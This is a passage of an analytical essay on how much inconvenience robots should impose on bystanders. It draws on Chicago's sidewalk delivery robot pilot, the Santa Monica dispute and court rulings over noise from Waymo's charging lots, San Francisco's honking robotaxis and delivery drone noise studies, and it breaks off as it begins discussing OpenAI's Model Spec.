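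A cleaning robot has even less reason to insist, because it can usually clean somewhere else and come back. Suppose someone needs another minute at a locker. If the robot drives 5 metres to another dirty patch at half a metre per second, cleans it and returns, it spends 20 seconds driving rather than 60 waiting.

Another argument for insisting is that people will take advantage of a robot that always yields. *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, a review of research methods, describes young children who deliberately blocked a robot's way, which led other researchers to work on how robots could recognize and avoid such bullying. But this doesn't show that yielding caused the behaviour, or that a more assertive robot would have stopped it. The Ulm and airport studies did not follow the same people over time, and the lift study covered only two short encounters, so they can't show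 whether people learn to exploit a robot.

The lift study offers weaker support. After a polite request, people who expected an assertive robot were the most willing to let it go first. Babel and colleagues conclude that the public may need to stop seeing robots as inferior. But people aren't exploiting a robot when they take a turn it is supposed to offer, and a robot that must not hurt anyone can insist only by starting to move and relying on people to stop. The participants watched videos, so they couldn't step in front of the robot as someone at a real lift could.

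An urgent delivery best justifies an exception, but passers-by can't check whether a delivery is urgent. The robot in the lift study used the word "urgently" about a meal. If every delivery company programmed its robots to do the same, people would have little reason to believe a robot that said its delivery of medicine was urgent.

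## Sidewalk delivery robots in Chicago

A cleaning robot can usually come back later, but a delivery robot has a customer waiting for a meal. Delivery robots also use public sidewalks, so a city can decide whether to allow them. In Chicago, residents, robot companies and aldermen (City Council members who each represent a ward) have argued since 2025 about how much inconvenience pedestrians should put up with.

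### A pilot with a very strict test

Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed a trial of delivery robots in July 2022. The City of Chicago's press release, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022), quotes the transport commissioner, who wanted to find out whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Taken literally, this standard means a robot would fail as soon as one person had to step around it. No delivery service could meet that standard, so in practice the city has to set a limit on inconvenience, and the press release doesn't include one.

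The companies operate under a permit that Chicago created for experiments. McDevitt (2025), in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, explains that the city issues it to businesses that fit no existing licence and might pose risks to the public. The permit lasts two years and normally can't be renewed. Robots may drive only in the zones its rules allow. In 2022, Grocery Dive reported that researchers considered sidewalk robots unready for permanent programmes, and that Chicago would probably review its trial halfway through.

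Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company, began deliveries in December 2024 in three areas just west of downtown, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). In May 2025, an alderman proposed extending Coco's permit by two years, and a city spokesperson told McDevitt that this would allow more time to test the business. Serve Robotics, also from Los Angeles, arrived in September 2025 and covered 14 neighbourhoods. By February 2026, each company had about 50 robots in the city, according to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). A month later, Serve alone was sending out about 75 a day, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026). A person always monitors each Coco robot, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves.

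### Hundreds of complaints and a handful of incidents

Josh Robertson, who lives in Lincoln Park, liked the robots until his family had to step out of the way of one. In the summer of 2025 he started a petition to pause the programme until the city publishes its findings on safety and accessibility, holds a public hearing and sets clear rules. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reported more than 800 signatures that November, and Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported more than 2,350 by 8 December. The total had reached about 3,700 by March 2026.

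The most common complaint was obstruction, for example by robots that stopped in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Some of it happened when the robots weren't delivering. In *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions* (Jordan, 2025), one man said that several robots at a time sometimes waited outside a restaurant and took up much of the sidewalk. Avoiding this should cause little delay. A robot that waited 20 metres away and drove to the door at 5 miles per hour when its order was ready would lose about nine seconds. Even a small weight on pedestrians' convenience would justify that delay at dinner time.

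By February 2026, Robertson had counted around 850 incident reports on the petition's form, but there were not necessarily 850 incidents. His campaign's website, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), says that more than 900 people had used the form's incident field by 17 February, some to describe collisions, obstruction or problems with access, and others to express concern about surveillance. The form is also part of a petition against the current programme, so people who walked past a robot without any trouble are unlikely to fill it in.

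The companies' own count is far lower. Coco and Serve reported a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk travel in 2025, according to a Chicago Tribune article that Government Technology reprinted as *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Their permits require them to report injuries, but that requirement doesn't cover a robot that only makes forty people walk around it. Even injuries can be disputed. One man said he tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches, while a company representative said he had walked away with no visible marks. Serve later processed a claim for him.

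So the low count and the high count could both be accurate, but neither measures how much the robots inconvenience people. In December 2025 Chicago added a category for delivery robots to 311, its line for non-emergency complaints, so residents can at least complain outside the campaign. But most people won't call the city about a five-second delay. To apply its original test, Chicago would have to watch some sidewalks and count how often people stop or turn aside, as the researchers in Ulm did, preferably both with and without robots present.

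Alderman Bill Conway, whose ward was one of the first to have robots, told Axios that he had received only a handful of questions. In the 1st Ward, where both companies wanted to expand, Alderman Daniel La Spata asked residents for their views, and 83.7 per cent of those who responded strongly disagreed with the expansion. He announced in February 2026 that neither company would expand further into the ward.

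People who dislike the robots were probably more likely to respond, so 83.7 per cent is a poor estimate of opinion across the ward. But La Spata had to decide, and he had no better measure of what pedestrians wanted. His decision kept robots off streets that didn't have them, but he did not ask Coco to leave the part of the ward where it already operated, so people there got no relief. This treats the existing service as the baseline, much like letting the courteous car go first because it was already moving.

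In March 2026, one robot from each company shattered a bus shelter's glass within the same week. Broken glass is more than a minor disruption, but the crashes led Serve to adjust how its robots behave around bus stops. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that, according to Serve's chief executive, software updates now make the robots slow down near shelters. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was serving its purpose by showing what worked and what needed to improve.

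### Several robots on one sidewalk

On Monday, 31 August 2026, a woman out for a run filmed a group of Coco robots crowding a sidewalk. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) gives the day, and CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) places the robots in Robertson's neighbourhood.

In a statement to ABC7 Chicago for *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco blamed a "sidewalk deployment error". It said several robots had changed routes simultaneously while leaving their station to start the day, and were back to normal within minutes. The company apologised for the inconvenience and said it had fixed the routing behaviour and added safeguards. These details come only from Coco, which didn't say how many people had to go around the robots.

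A planner that considers one robot at a time can easily miss the disruption that several robots cause together. Suppose a sidewalk is 2.5 metres wide and each robot takes up 60 cm. One robot leaves 1.9 metres free, and three side by side leave 70 cm, which most walkers can still get through. A fourth leaves only 10 cm, which blocks the sidewalk. If each robot's software ignores the other robots, it will estimate that stopping barely disrupts pedestrians, and all four estimates will be wrong. Raising the weight on disruption wouldn't help much, because the software would be multiplying it by a number close to zero. The software needs to take in the other robots' positions, which should be possible when the same company runs all of them.

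The pilot will end after May 2027 unless the City Council acts. The two city departments in charge of it review monthly reports from the companies. Serve Robotics' blog post *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago’s 6th Ward* presents an event where residents could meet the robots as a step in the company's planned expansion. The 6th Ward is on the South Side, where neither company operated in February.

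### Would the food have come by car?

The companies argue mainly that their robots replace cars. A Serve spokesperson told Axios that two-ton cars make about 90 per cent of deliveries over the last stretch to the customer, and that replacing them makes streets safer and reduces congestion and emissions. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's fleet in Chicago, asked on WBEZ whether people who want no robots at all are happy for their neighbour's burrito to arrive in a car or truck instead.

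This argument depends on what would have happened without the robot. If a robot's trip replaces a car that would have double-parked in a bike lane, pedestrians may lose a few seconds while cyclists and drivers gain more. But Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, told Axios in 2024 that robots would complement human drivers instead of replacing them. The company also says robots help restaurants at the busiest times. Without a robot, some of those orders might have gone undelivered, and others might have come by bicycle. The dispatcher at Cut Cats, a Chicago bicycle courier company, worries that apps will switch to robots.

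In an invented example, each robot delivery delays pedestrians by a total of 15 seconds, and each car delivery delays other road users by a total of 20. Ten robot deliveries therefore cause 150 seconds of delay. They prevent 200 seconds if all ten replace car deliveries, but only 120 if six do. The robots reduce total delay only if more than three-quarters of their deliveries would otherwise have been made by car. The companies are in a good position to estimate that share from their orders, and it would be more useful to the Council than the number of miles driven.

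Serve also argues that its robots are gentler than cars. Vignesh Ram of Serve told Jordan that a robot has 1/3,000th of a car's kinetic energy. That is a good reason to expect less severe injuries when a robot hits someone, but it has little to do with obstruction, because a stationary robot can still block a doorway.

The companies' third argument is that the robots are considerate. Both companies told CBS News that their robots can't go faster than 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians. A Coco representative told WBEZ that robot delivery "isn't designed to compete on raw speed". If so, the company should be able to accept slightly slower deliveries. Serve says its average delivery takes about 18 minutes. If a robot met 30 people on the way and waited 4 seconds for each, the delivery would take 2 minutes longer, or about 11 per cent. Whether this would help pedestrians depends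 on where the robot waited.

### Who makes room on the street

*Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) describes what happened when delivery robots stopped on sidewalks in California. In autumn 2021, planning students from San José State University watched robots from Kiwibot for nine hours in downtown San José and three hours at a nearby shopping mall. The robots were about 52 by 41 by 51 cm, much smaller than a cleaning machine. They stopped often, seemingly at random. People stopped too, looked at the smile or frown displayed on the robot's front, and then walked around it or changed direction. Robots went around people far less often.

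The stopped cleaning robot at the airport had a similar effect. A company could truthfully say that such a robot stops for pedestrians, even though the pedestrians are usually the ones who go around it.

The robots in San José never hit anyone. Of the incidents the students recorded, 43 per cent were close calls with a person and 14 per cent with an animal. We can't work out from these figures how likely a pedestrian was to have a close call, because they aren't shares of all encounters. Crowding made encounters more frequent. Almost 40 per cent of everything the students recorded happened during the three hours at the mall. They recorded about twice as much per hour there as downtown, where the sidewalks were wide and uncrowded.

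More than 90 per cent of the 82 pedestrians the students surveyed reacted positively to the idea of delivery robots, and more than 80 per cent said they felt safe or very safe around them. But many had never seen one in person, and more than 70 per cent said they would consider using the service, so a large share were answering as possible customers. Kiwibot provided logistical support for the project.

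Attitudes may change once the robots are part of daily life. Ainsley Harris, another Lincoln Park resident, told WBEZ that she first found Coco's pink and orange robots "kind of cute". She often walks with a stroller, a dog and a child on a bike, and she began to dislike the robots as more of them appeared on the narrow sidewalks and she had to watch out for them. The San José survey and the response in Chicago's 1st Ward don't show how common this change is, because they covered different people and different questions. But a city that surveys pedestrians in the first weeks of a trial will probably find more goodwill than it would a year later.

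In England, Pelikan and colleagues looked more closely at how people let robots pass. Over three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton, they recorded about 12 hours of video of Starship robots, which are knee-high and weigh about 35 kg. They ordered deliveries and followed the robots from the shop to the customer, along with other robots they came across. One pedestrian interrupted their journey to press the button at a road crossing for a robot. Children blocked a robot while they inspected it, and one passer-by pulled a robot's antenna.

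Such moments were only a small part of what happened. People rarely paid the robots much attention, yet Pelikan and colleagues conclude that the robots got through because people "granted passage" to them by accommodating them in many small ways. If people make room without thinking about it, each encounter is probably a very small burden, and a weight based on their annoyance would be low. But people may not report something they hardly notice, so complaint lines and questionnaires will miss much of this accommodation.

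Helping a stuck robot takes more effort. During nine hours of observation in San José, the robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, an average of one problem every 45 minutes. Bystanders got the robots moving again every time. In one case, construction workers went out of their way to free a robot from wires on a building site. Alexander worries that people might endanger themselves to rescue a robot from somewhere like a light rail track. In Chicago, passers-by have helped robots stuck in snow.

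This help is efficient if only time is counted. If an employee would need 10 minutes to reach a stuck robot and a passer-by can free it in 30 seconds, the robot gets going nine and a half minutes sooner. The help is then worthwhile unless a second of the passer-by's time is worth more than 19 seconds of the robot's. But the company gets the benefit, while the passer-by gets nothing except perhaps some satisfaction. A company that can rely on strangers also has less reason to pay for snow tyres or more staff. Passers-by can at least choose whether to help, whereas people whose path is blocked by a robot don't choose to be delayed.

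### When there is no way around

Most walkers can get past a stopped robot by turning sideways or stepping off the curb, but a wheelchair user can do neither. A robot 60 cm wide that stops in the middle of a sidewalk 1.5 metres wide leaves 45 cm on each side, which is enough for a walker to squeeze past but not for a wheelchair 65 cm across. If the robot stopped against a wall instead, it would leave 90 cm on one side, and either could pass.

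The wheelchair user then has to either wait for the robot to move, or go back to the last ramp or driveway and continue in the road. If this takes two minutes and 99 walkers are each delayed by a second, the average delay is only 2.2 seconds. A 5-second limit on the average delay would allow the robot to stop there, but a 15-second limit on each person's delay would not.

Blocked curb ramps are a particular problem because someone in a wheelchair may have no other way off the road. The University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship robots after a student who uses a wheelchair wrote on Twitter that one had partly blocked a ramp, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021). A ten-second delay could leave someone who is crossing the street still in the road when the traffic light changes, so the delay isn't minor even if nobody gets hurt.

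Robertson told CBS News that people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches were among those affected in the reports he had received, though he didn't say how many. In San José, the students interviewed 26 residents and representatives of 13 community organizations. None mentioned seeing or hearing of a robot blocking a sidewalk, but their main concern was that one might block a route disabled people need. The magazine Policy Options reports similar concerns about older and disabled people in Canada, where a few incidents with small numbers of robots were enough to cause a backlash.

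This evidence shows that the problem is real but not how often it happens. A disabled person who avoids a street because of the robots won't appear in any count of incidents on that street. To measure the problem, the city would have to ask disabled residents what has happened to them and where they have stopped going. Publishing the accessibility findings that Robertson has asked for would be a start.

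### Caps, zones, fees and bans

Cities and states have mostly chosen limits, the strictest of which is a ban. CBS News reports that Toronto banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021 and that San Francisco has restricted them. A ban keeps robots from blocking ramps, but it also forbids a trip along an empty street at six in the morning.

The City of Boston describes a looser set of limits for testing delivery robots. Companies should start with no more than 12 robots and gradually add more if the test goes safely. The robots should run only between 5 a.m. and midnight, stay off the streets during snow emergencies and parades, and take extra care near schools and housing for older people.

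| Rule | What it restricts | Closest decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto's ban | Any robot on a sidewalk or in a bike lane | Limit of zero |
| Boston's starting number | Robots operating at one time | Limit |
| Boston's operating hours | When robots may drive | Limit |
| Chicago's permit zones and the 1st Ward decision | Where robots may drive | Limit |
| Chicago's requirement to pay for broken bus shelters | Nothing, but the company bears the cost of damage | Weighted sum |

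These limits restrict the number of robots, the hours or the area rather than disruption itself. An inspector can check those far more easily than seconds of delay, but a company can comply and still get in people's way. Twelve robots outside one restaurant would block the sidewalk, even though the same number spread over a city might hardly bother anyone. A cap on fleet size wouldn't necessarily have prevented the problem in August, when Coco's robots crowded together.

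Speed and weight caps address disruption less directly, because they mainly reduce the harm from a collision. A slower robot might startle people less, but it wouldn't necessarily pass fewer of them. Suppose everyone on a sidewalk walks at 3 miles per hour, half in each direction. A robot travelling at 5 miles per hour passes some of them head-on and overtakes others. At 3 miles per hour, it passes the same total number of people, because it overtakes nobody but takes longer to arrive and so passes more people head-on.

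A fee would work more like a weighted sum, since a company could pay to cause some disruption and would save money by causing less. Companies in Chicago already have to pay for the bus shelters their robots break, and the city could charge them for delaying pedestrians too. If a company paid 50 cents for each minute that its robots delayed pedestrians, and a minute of a robot's time was worth 10 cents to the company, a planner that minimized the company's costs would give pedestrian delay a weight of 5 relative to the robot's time.

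The delay is hard to measure. The robots' cameras could do it, but some residents object to the cameras, and every Coco robot has five that record constantly. A flat fee for each mile would need no video, but it would be the same on an empty street as in a crowd, so it would encourage companies to drive less without giving them a reason to choose quieter streets. It also wouldn't pay the person who had to step aside, unless the city spent the money on something like wider sidewalks.

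State laws can change who has to make room. By early 2021, ten states and Washington, D.C. had passed laws explicitly allowing delivery robots, and Pennsylvania classed them as pedestrians. If pedestrian status meant that a robot's time counted as much as a person's, people would sometimes have to make way for a robot, as warehouse workers do for a colleague with a heavy cart. A duty to yield would rule this out by setting the limit on delaying pedestrians at zero. Neither rule would determine where a robot may stop.

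A more useful limit for wheelchair users would be a minimum width that robots must leave clear whenever they stop, including at curb ramps. Robots would have to stay off sidewalks too narrow for this. But people interviewed in San José pointed out that poorly maintained sidewalks are probably more common in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, so this rule might leave those neighbourhoods without robot deliveries, although some of their residents might need them most. A city could widen the sidewalks, which would help wheelchair users whether or not any robots came.

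The table omits slack because slack protects the company's schedule, which a city has little reason to guarantee. A company could still use it to decide how much time its robots should give up beyond what the law requires. Customers can choose a human courier if robots become too slow, and in Chicago they can opt out of robot delivery entirely.

Cities can also revise their rules as they learn. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Final Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* requires companies to renew their permits every year and reserves the city's right to change the terms. In Chicago's pilot, the robots will lose their permission to operate after May 2027 if the Council can't agree on how much inconvenience is acceptable.

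## Noise at home from robotaxi charging lots and delivery drones

Pedestrians can usually get past a delivery robot in a few seconds, but people who live next to a robot depot may have to listen to it all night. Residents of Santa Monica, California, have spent most of two years in a dispute over this kind of noise with Waymo, which runs driverless electric taxis. Night is a convenient time to charge the cars because fewer people want rides, but it is also when the neighbours want to sleep.

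### Two charging lots on Broadway

In November 2024, Waymo began using two lots that the charging company Voltera runs on Broadway in Santa Monica. The city had issued permits in October 2023 that allowed charging around the clock, according to Waymo's legal complaint, as reported in the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*.

Dozens of homes are within 100 feet (30 metres) of the lots. A year later, the city sent Waymo a letter citing neighbours' reports of runs of 12, 24, 40 and 85 beeps from reversing cars. Neighbours also described humming, workers' voices, flashing lights and the clunk of cars driving over manhole covers in an alley. As many as 58 cars sometimes charged at one site, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo hits deadline for ending overnight operations in Santa Monica*. Late on 2 November 2025, dozens of cars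 filled the alley, and attendants took about 20 minutes to clear them. A few residents said they had started to hear beeping when there was none.

Waymo tried several remedies. It closed one of the lots overnight from mid-March to mid-April 2025 and kept its cars out of the alley during that time, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo operations persist despite Nov. 26 deadline to end overnight work*. In July it changed the beep settings.

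The complaints don't clearly show how much the July change helped. The city's complaint line received more than 40 reports about the lots in 2025 from at least 15 residents, more than half of them after the start of August. Yet Waymo's lawsuit quotes the city as confirming in September that noise complaints had subsided. Complaints may have fallen and then risen again, or more people may have learned where to complain as the dispute became better known.

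On 18 November 2025, the Santa Monica City Council voted 6–0 to demand that operations at Waymo's charging lots stop between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo kept operating during those hours. In December the city sent ten more specific demands. One would have let only one car enter at a time, and another would have restricted Waymo's overnight driving within half a mile of the lots. Waymo sued on 17 December, asking a court to declare its operations lawful, and the city countersued a week later (Hall, 2026, *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*).

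### When an annoyance becomes a nuisance

The city based its case on public nuisance, which covers activities that interfere with a whole neighbourhood or a considerable number of people. Almost any business annoys somebody, so the legal test has to exclude ordinary annoyance. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court required the interference to be both substantial and unreasonable. Interference is substantial if it would seriously bother a normal person, and unreasonable if the harm outweighs the activity's social value.

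A faint hum that only an unusually light sleeper notices is not substantial, even if the machine making it is useless. A fire engine's siren may wake a whole street, but it is reasonable because the fire is worse. The requirement of substantial harm is therefore a threshold, while judging whether the harm is reasonable is like taking a weighted sum of harms and benefits.

Santa Monica's noise rules similarly protect "persons of normal sensitivity". In its letter, the city said that the lots broke these rules, citing the noise's volume, intensity and duration, the distance to homes, the low background noise at night and the hour. This standard stops one very sensitive neighbour from closing a business, but it can give too little protection to the people whom noise harms most. In a sworn statement reported in Fox LA's *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations* (2026),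 a mother said the noise woke her autistic five-year-old son two to four nights a week. If most children would have slept through it, his lost sleep would count for little under this standard.

One of Waymo's better arguments rests on the city's own measurements. Code enforcement staff found that the sound at one of the lots did not break the city's noise ordinance, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica Orders Waymo to Halt Overnight Operations at Charging Facilities*. Waymo also says in its lawsuit that the city never cited it for a violation.

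A sound can comply with a noise limit and still wake people, especially if the limit applies to an average. Suppose the background at night is 40 decibels and a car makes 85 half-second beeps of 60 decibels in an hour. The beeps last 42.5 seconds in total, so they raise the hourly average by only about 3 decibels. But a person in bed hears a sound 20 decibels above the background 85 times. An engineer who used the hourly average as D would miss most of what the neighbours were complaining about.

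The two sides also used different baselines. Residents compared the noise with nights before the cars arrived. Waymo pointed to permits that explicitly allowed 24-hour charging, and to a state law that limits how far cities can obstruct charging stations. Compared with what the permits allowed, a car charging at 3 a.m. adds no disruption. The city replied that the state's permit rules for charging stations don't cover how a company runs a station once it is built. A company that relied on a permit when it paid for a site has a fair complaint if the city later changes the hours. But the neighbours didn't grant the permit, and they could hardly have predicted 85 beeps from a permit for 24-hour charging.

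### How the judge weighed sleep against charging

On 27 July 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips of the Los Angeles County Superior Court barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. He found a reasonable probability that the city would win. He also decided that residents would suffer more without the order than Waymo would under it, partly because Waymo could still offer rides at night with cars charged during the day, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026).

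Phillips accepted that Waymo had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic, but he found that these efforts had not been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance" (Casuso, 2026, *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations*). By this standard, halving a disturbance is not enough if what remains is still a nuisance.

The residents' losses probably carried more weight than Waymo's from the start, so Waymo needed strong evidence of its own losses to overcome that. The California Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its own ordinance and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the public's harm is greater, unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. Phillips used similar terms when he later refused to suspend his order.

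His point about daytime charging is important because the harm to Waymo's service should be measured against its next-best plan, not against having no service at all. The ban would still lose Waymo some rides, because a car that charges at 5 p.m. instead of 3 a.m. misses riders at a busy time. Suppose, for illustration, that the ban prevents 100 rides a day and 25 awakenings a night. It is then worthwhile if waking someone is at least as bad as losing four rides. Most of those riders could take another taxi, so each lost ride matters less, but the people in bed have no substitute for sleep.

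Waymo could estimate the number of lost rides from its own records. It says more than 50,000 rides began or ended in Santa Monica in November 2025, and that the lots serve its whole Los Angeles area. In August 2026 its lawyers told Phillips that the ban was already affecting thousands of people. He was not persuaded, because their request relied mainly on a marketing employee's statement, which appeared to be hearsay, according to *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026).

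Waymo then went to the Court of Appeal. On 14 August, before the city had filed its opposition, the court temporarily paused the ban, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026). Waymo resumed running the lots around the clock. In September, after hearing from both sides, the court extended the pause until it decides the appeal.

*Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) says the court "overturned" the injunction, but the order it quotes grants only a stay. Under a stay, the existing ban can take effect again if Waymo loses the appeal, whereas the city would need a new order to close the lots at night if the appeal court had overturned the injunction. The quoted order also doesn't address whether the noise is a nuisance or how to compare lost sleep with lost rides.

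Phillips had scheduled a conference for 23 October to review possible improvements to the lots. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) still described the ban as stayed in late November. The burden of the delay therefore falls on the neighbours until the appeal ends, rather than on Waymo, as it would have under the July order.

### What the cars do and what the company chose

Some of the disturbance comes from how the cars behave, and some from decisions that no car can change.

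| Disturbance | What controls it | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing beeps | Car software, within federal rules | Made the beeps quieter inside the lots |
| Queues in the alley | Routing software and the number of cars sent | Changed routes and let fewer cars move at once |
| Flashing lights | Car software | Released an update to turn lights off during charging |
| Vacuum cleaners | Rules for staff | Banned vacuuming from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
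| Activity near homes at 3 a.m. | Choice of site and hours | Closed one lot overnight for about a month |

A route planner that gave weight to neighbours' sleep could avoid the alley or have a car wait elsewhere until a charger was free. It could also send cars to a more distant lot, if Waymo had one with room, but that would mean more driving past other people's homes. However high the weight, it couldn't move the chargers away from the homes. Waymo decides where the lots are and when they open, so the weight its managers give to neighbours' sleep when they rent a site matters most.

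Waymo says software updates cut the noise from reversing beeps by more than 90 per cent, but it is unclear what this figure measures. If it measures sound energy, a 90 per cent cut is 10 decibels, which people typically hear as about half as loud. If it measures the number of beeps, a run of 85 would fall to 8 or fewer, and a sleeper would notice a much bigger difference. Waymo also expected a December 2025 update to cut long waits by more than half, but seven months later Phillips still found a probable nuisance.

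The neighbours' behaviour makes it harder to tell what caused some of the disruption. Some residents made the cars queue by putting traffic cones in the alleys or standing in the way, which they called "stacking the Waymos". Waymo argued in court that residents' interference had created the nuisance. In its own lawsuit, however, it attributed only about 15 per cent of reported congestion incidents to deliberate obstruction, all by one resident. Even if that is right, about 85 per cent had another cause, and blocked cars don't explain why people were talking in the lots at night.

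The reversing beep is a harder problem because it protects people. Electric cars are quiet at low speed, so someone walking behind one may not hear it coming, and a blind pedestrian can't see it either. US safety rules therefore require these cars to make a sound when they reverse. The sound also reaches people asleep nearby, who are in no danger from the car.

The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo reduces noise inside local storage depots* reports that Waymo consulted federal regulators and then lowered the beep's volume only for cars driving themselves inside its secured depots, leaving it unchanged on public streets. This makes sense because the people behind a car in a closed depot are mostly workers who expect cars to move, while on a street they could be anyone. The quieter beep shifts some risk to the workers, so the company would need to check that they can still hear the cars.

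A better layout could reduce the noise without reducing the protection, because cars that could drive in at one end and out at the other would reverse less often. Waymo has proposed a second entrance, along with walls, plants and awnings to block noise and light, but all of these need the city's approval. Neither a second entrance nor a wall would delay the cars much once built.

### Cars that honked at each other in San Francisco

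From 28 July 2024, Waymo cars honked warnings at each other at night in a rented parking lot at 2nd and Harrison streets in San Francisco. People in the apartments next door said the honking was too loud to sleep through, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

The cause was a new safety feature that made a Waymo car honk if another vehicle came too close while reversing towards it. A company spokesperson told Business Insider that the feature worked well in the city, but that Waymo hadn't expected it to happen so often in its own lots. When many cars tried to park in a small space, one reversing car could set off a chain reaction of honking.

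A honk on the street may stop a human driver from backing into a Waymo. In the lot, the reversing vehicle was usually another Waymo with nobody inside to hear the honk, so honking did little to prevent collisions there, even though that was where it disturbed the most people. To stay quiet in the lot, a car would have needed to detect that the other one had no driver.

The noise also grew faster than the number of cars. Five cars can form 10 pairs, and 20 cars can form 190. If each pair were equally likely to get too close, four times as many cars would produce 19 times as many honks. One neighbour told a television station that the noise began with a few honks "here and there" and got worse as more cars arrived. A test with two or three cars would probably have missed the problem.

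Waymo announced a software fix in mid-August, but residents reported that the honking continued. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* describes how a company director later joined a livestream that one neighbour had set up to record the noise, and announced that the cars no longer honked at each other. The San Francisco episode lasted weeks, whereas the Santa Monica dispute has lasted since 2024. In San Francisco, Waymo could remove a sound that had almost no use in the lot, with little effect on its service. Santa Monica's neighbours also object to the cars' movement, the staff who look after them and the operating hours, and Waymo can't remove all of those with a software update and still charge cars there overnight.

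### How annoying a delivery drone sounds

It is hard to tell from complaints and sworn statements how much more a noise bothers people than a familiar one does. In *Initial Investigation into the Psychoacoustic Properties of Small Unmanned Aerial System Noise*, NASA researchers Christian and Cabell (2017) played recordings of small drones and road vehicles to 38 people, who rated how annoying each sound was. A drone was about as annoying as a road vehicle that measured 5.6 decibels higher.

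A difference of 5.6 decibels means the road vehicle produced about 3.6 times as much sound energy. An operator that compares drones with vans by decibels alone will therefore underestimate how much the drones annoy people. The listeners were awake in a laboratory and heard each sound briefly, so we can't tell from the test how many people a drone would wake or whether neighbours would get used to it.

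The number of trips also matters. Suppose a van carrying ten parcels for the neighbourhood passes a house once. If drones deliver the parcels one at a time, they pass the house 20 times, counting return flights. If annoyance depends on total sound energy, as is commonly assumed, 20 passes add 13 decibels compared with one. With the extra 5.6 decibels from the NASA test, each drone would have to be nearly 19 decibels quieter than the van to cause the same annoyance. If ten separate cars would otherwise have brought the parcels, each drone would need to be only about 9 decibels quieter than a car.

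In 2018, Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began a delivery trial in Bonython, a suburb of Canberra. Many residents complained about the drones' high-pitched whine, and the territory's Legislative Assembly held an inquiry. The territory had limited power to act because aircraft noise is mainly a federal matter in Australia. Santa Monica had a similar problem because the beeps fall under federal rules. Wing developed a quieter drone with a lower-pitched sound. When Australia's aviation safety regulator approved a regular service in north Canberra in 2019, it allowed flights only during set hours, with a later start at weekends.

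Wing's quieter drone reduced the disturbance from each flight, and the regulator's limits on flying hours protected people's sleep, but the total noise would still grow if the number of flights grew. In College Station, Texas, Amazon wanted to raise its limit from 200 drone flights a day to 469. After residents complained about the noise, the mayor objected in a 2024 letter to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airspace.

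If Amazon spread the flights evenly over 12 hours, increasing them from 200 to 469 a day would shorten the gap between them from 3.6 minutes to about a minute and a half. With the same drones, the total sound energy would rise by 3.7 decibels. Amazon planned to use a quieter model, but it would have to be 3.7 decibels quieter just to offset the extra flights. Even then, a resident trying to read in the garden might prefer 200 louder interruptions to 469 quieter ones. Amazon ended its deliveries from College Station in 2025.

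## What written rules tell AI models about people outside the task

Most of the robots discussed so far follow a route planner or a fixed schedule, and an engineer can look up the number that sets how far they give way. Some newer robots get their plans from general-purpose AI models, which take instructions in ordinary language. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), for example, describes robot models that Google DeepMind built on Gemini, its general-purpose model. AI companies publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and for a robot that runs on such a model, a sentence about third parties may have to take the place of the weight w.

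Suppose someone asks a household robot at two o'clock to vacuum the flat before guests arrive at three. The job takes 20 minutes. Through the wall, the robot hears a neighbour on the phone, who would struggle to hear over the vacuum cleaner. The robot can wait up to 40 minutes, or start in a room further away, and still finish by three. If the guests are due at twenty past two instead, each minute the robot waits leaves more of the floor dirty when they arrive.

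### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Instructions from OpenAI, from developers and from users come next. Guidelines come last, and a model may set them aside based on context alone.

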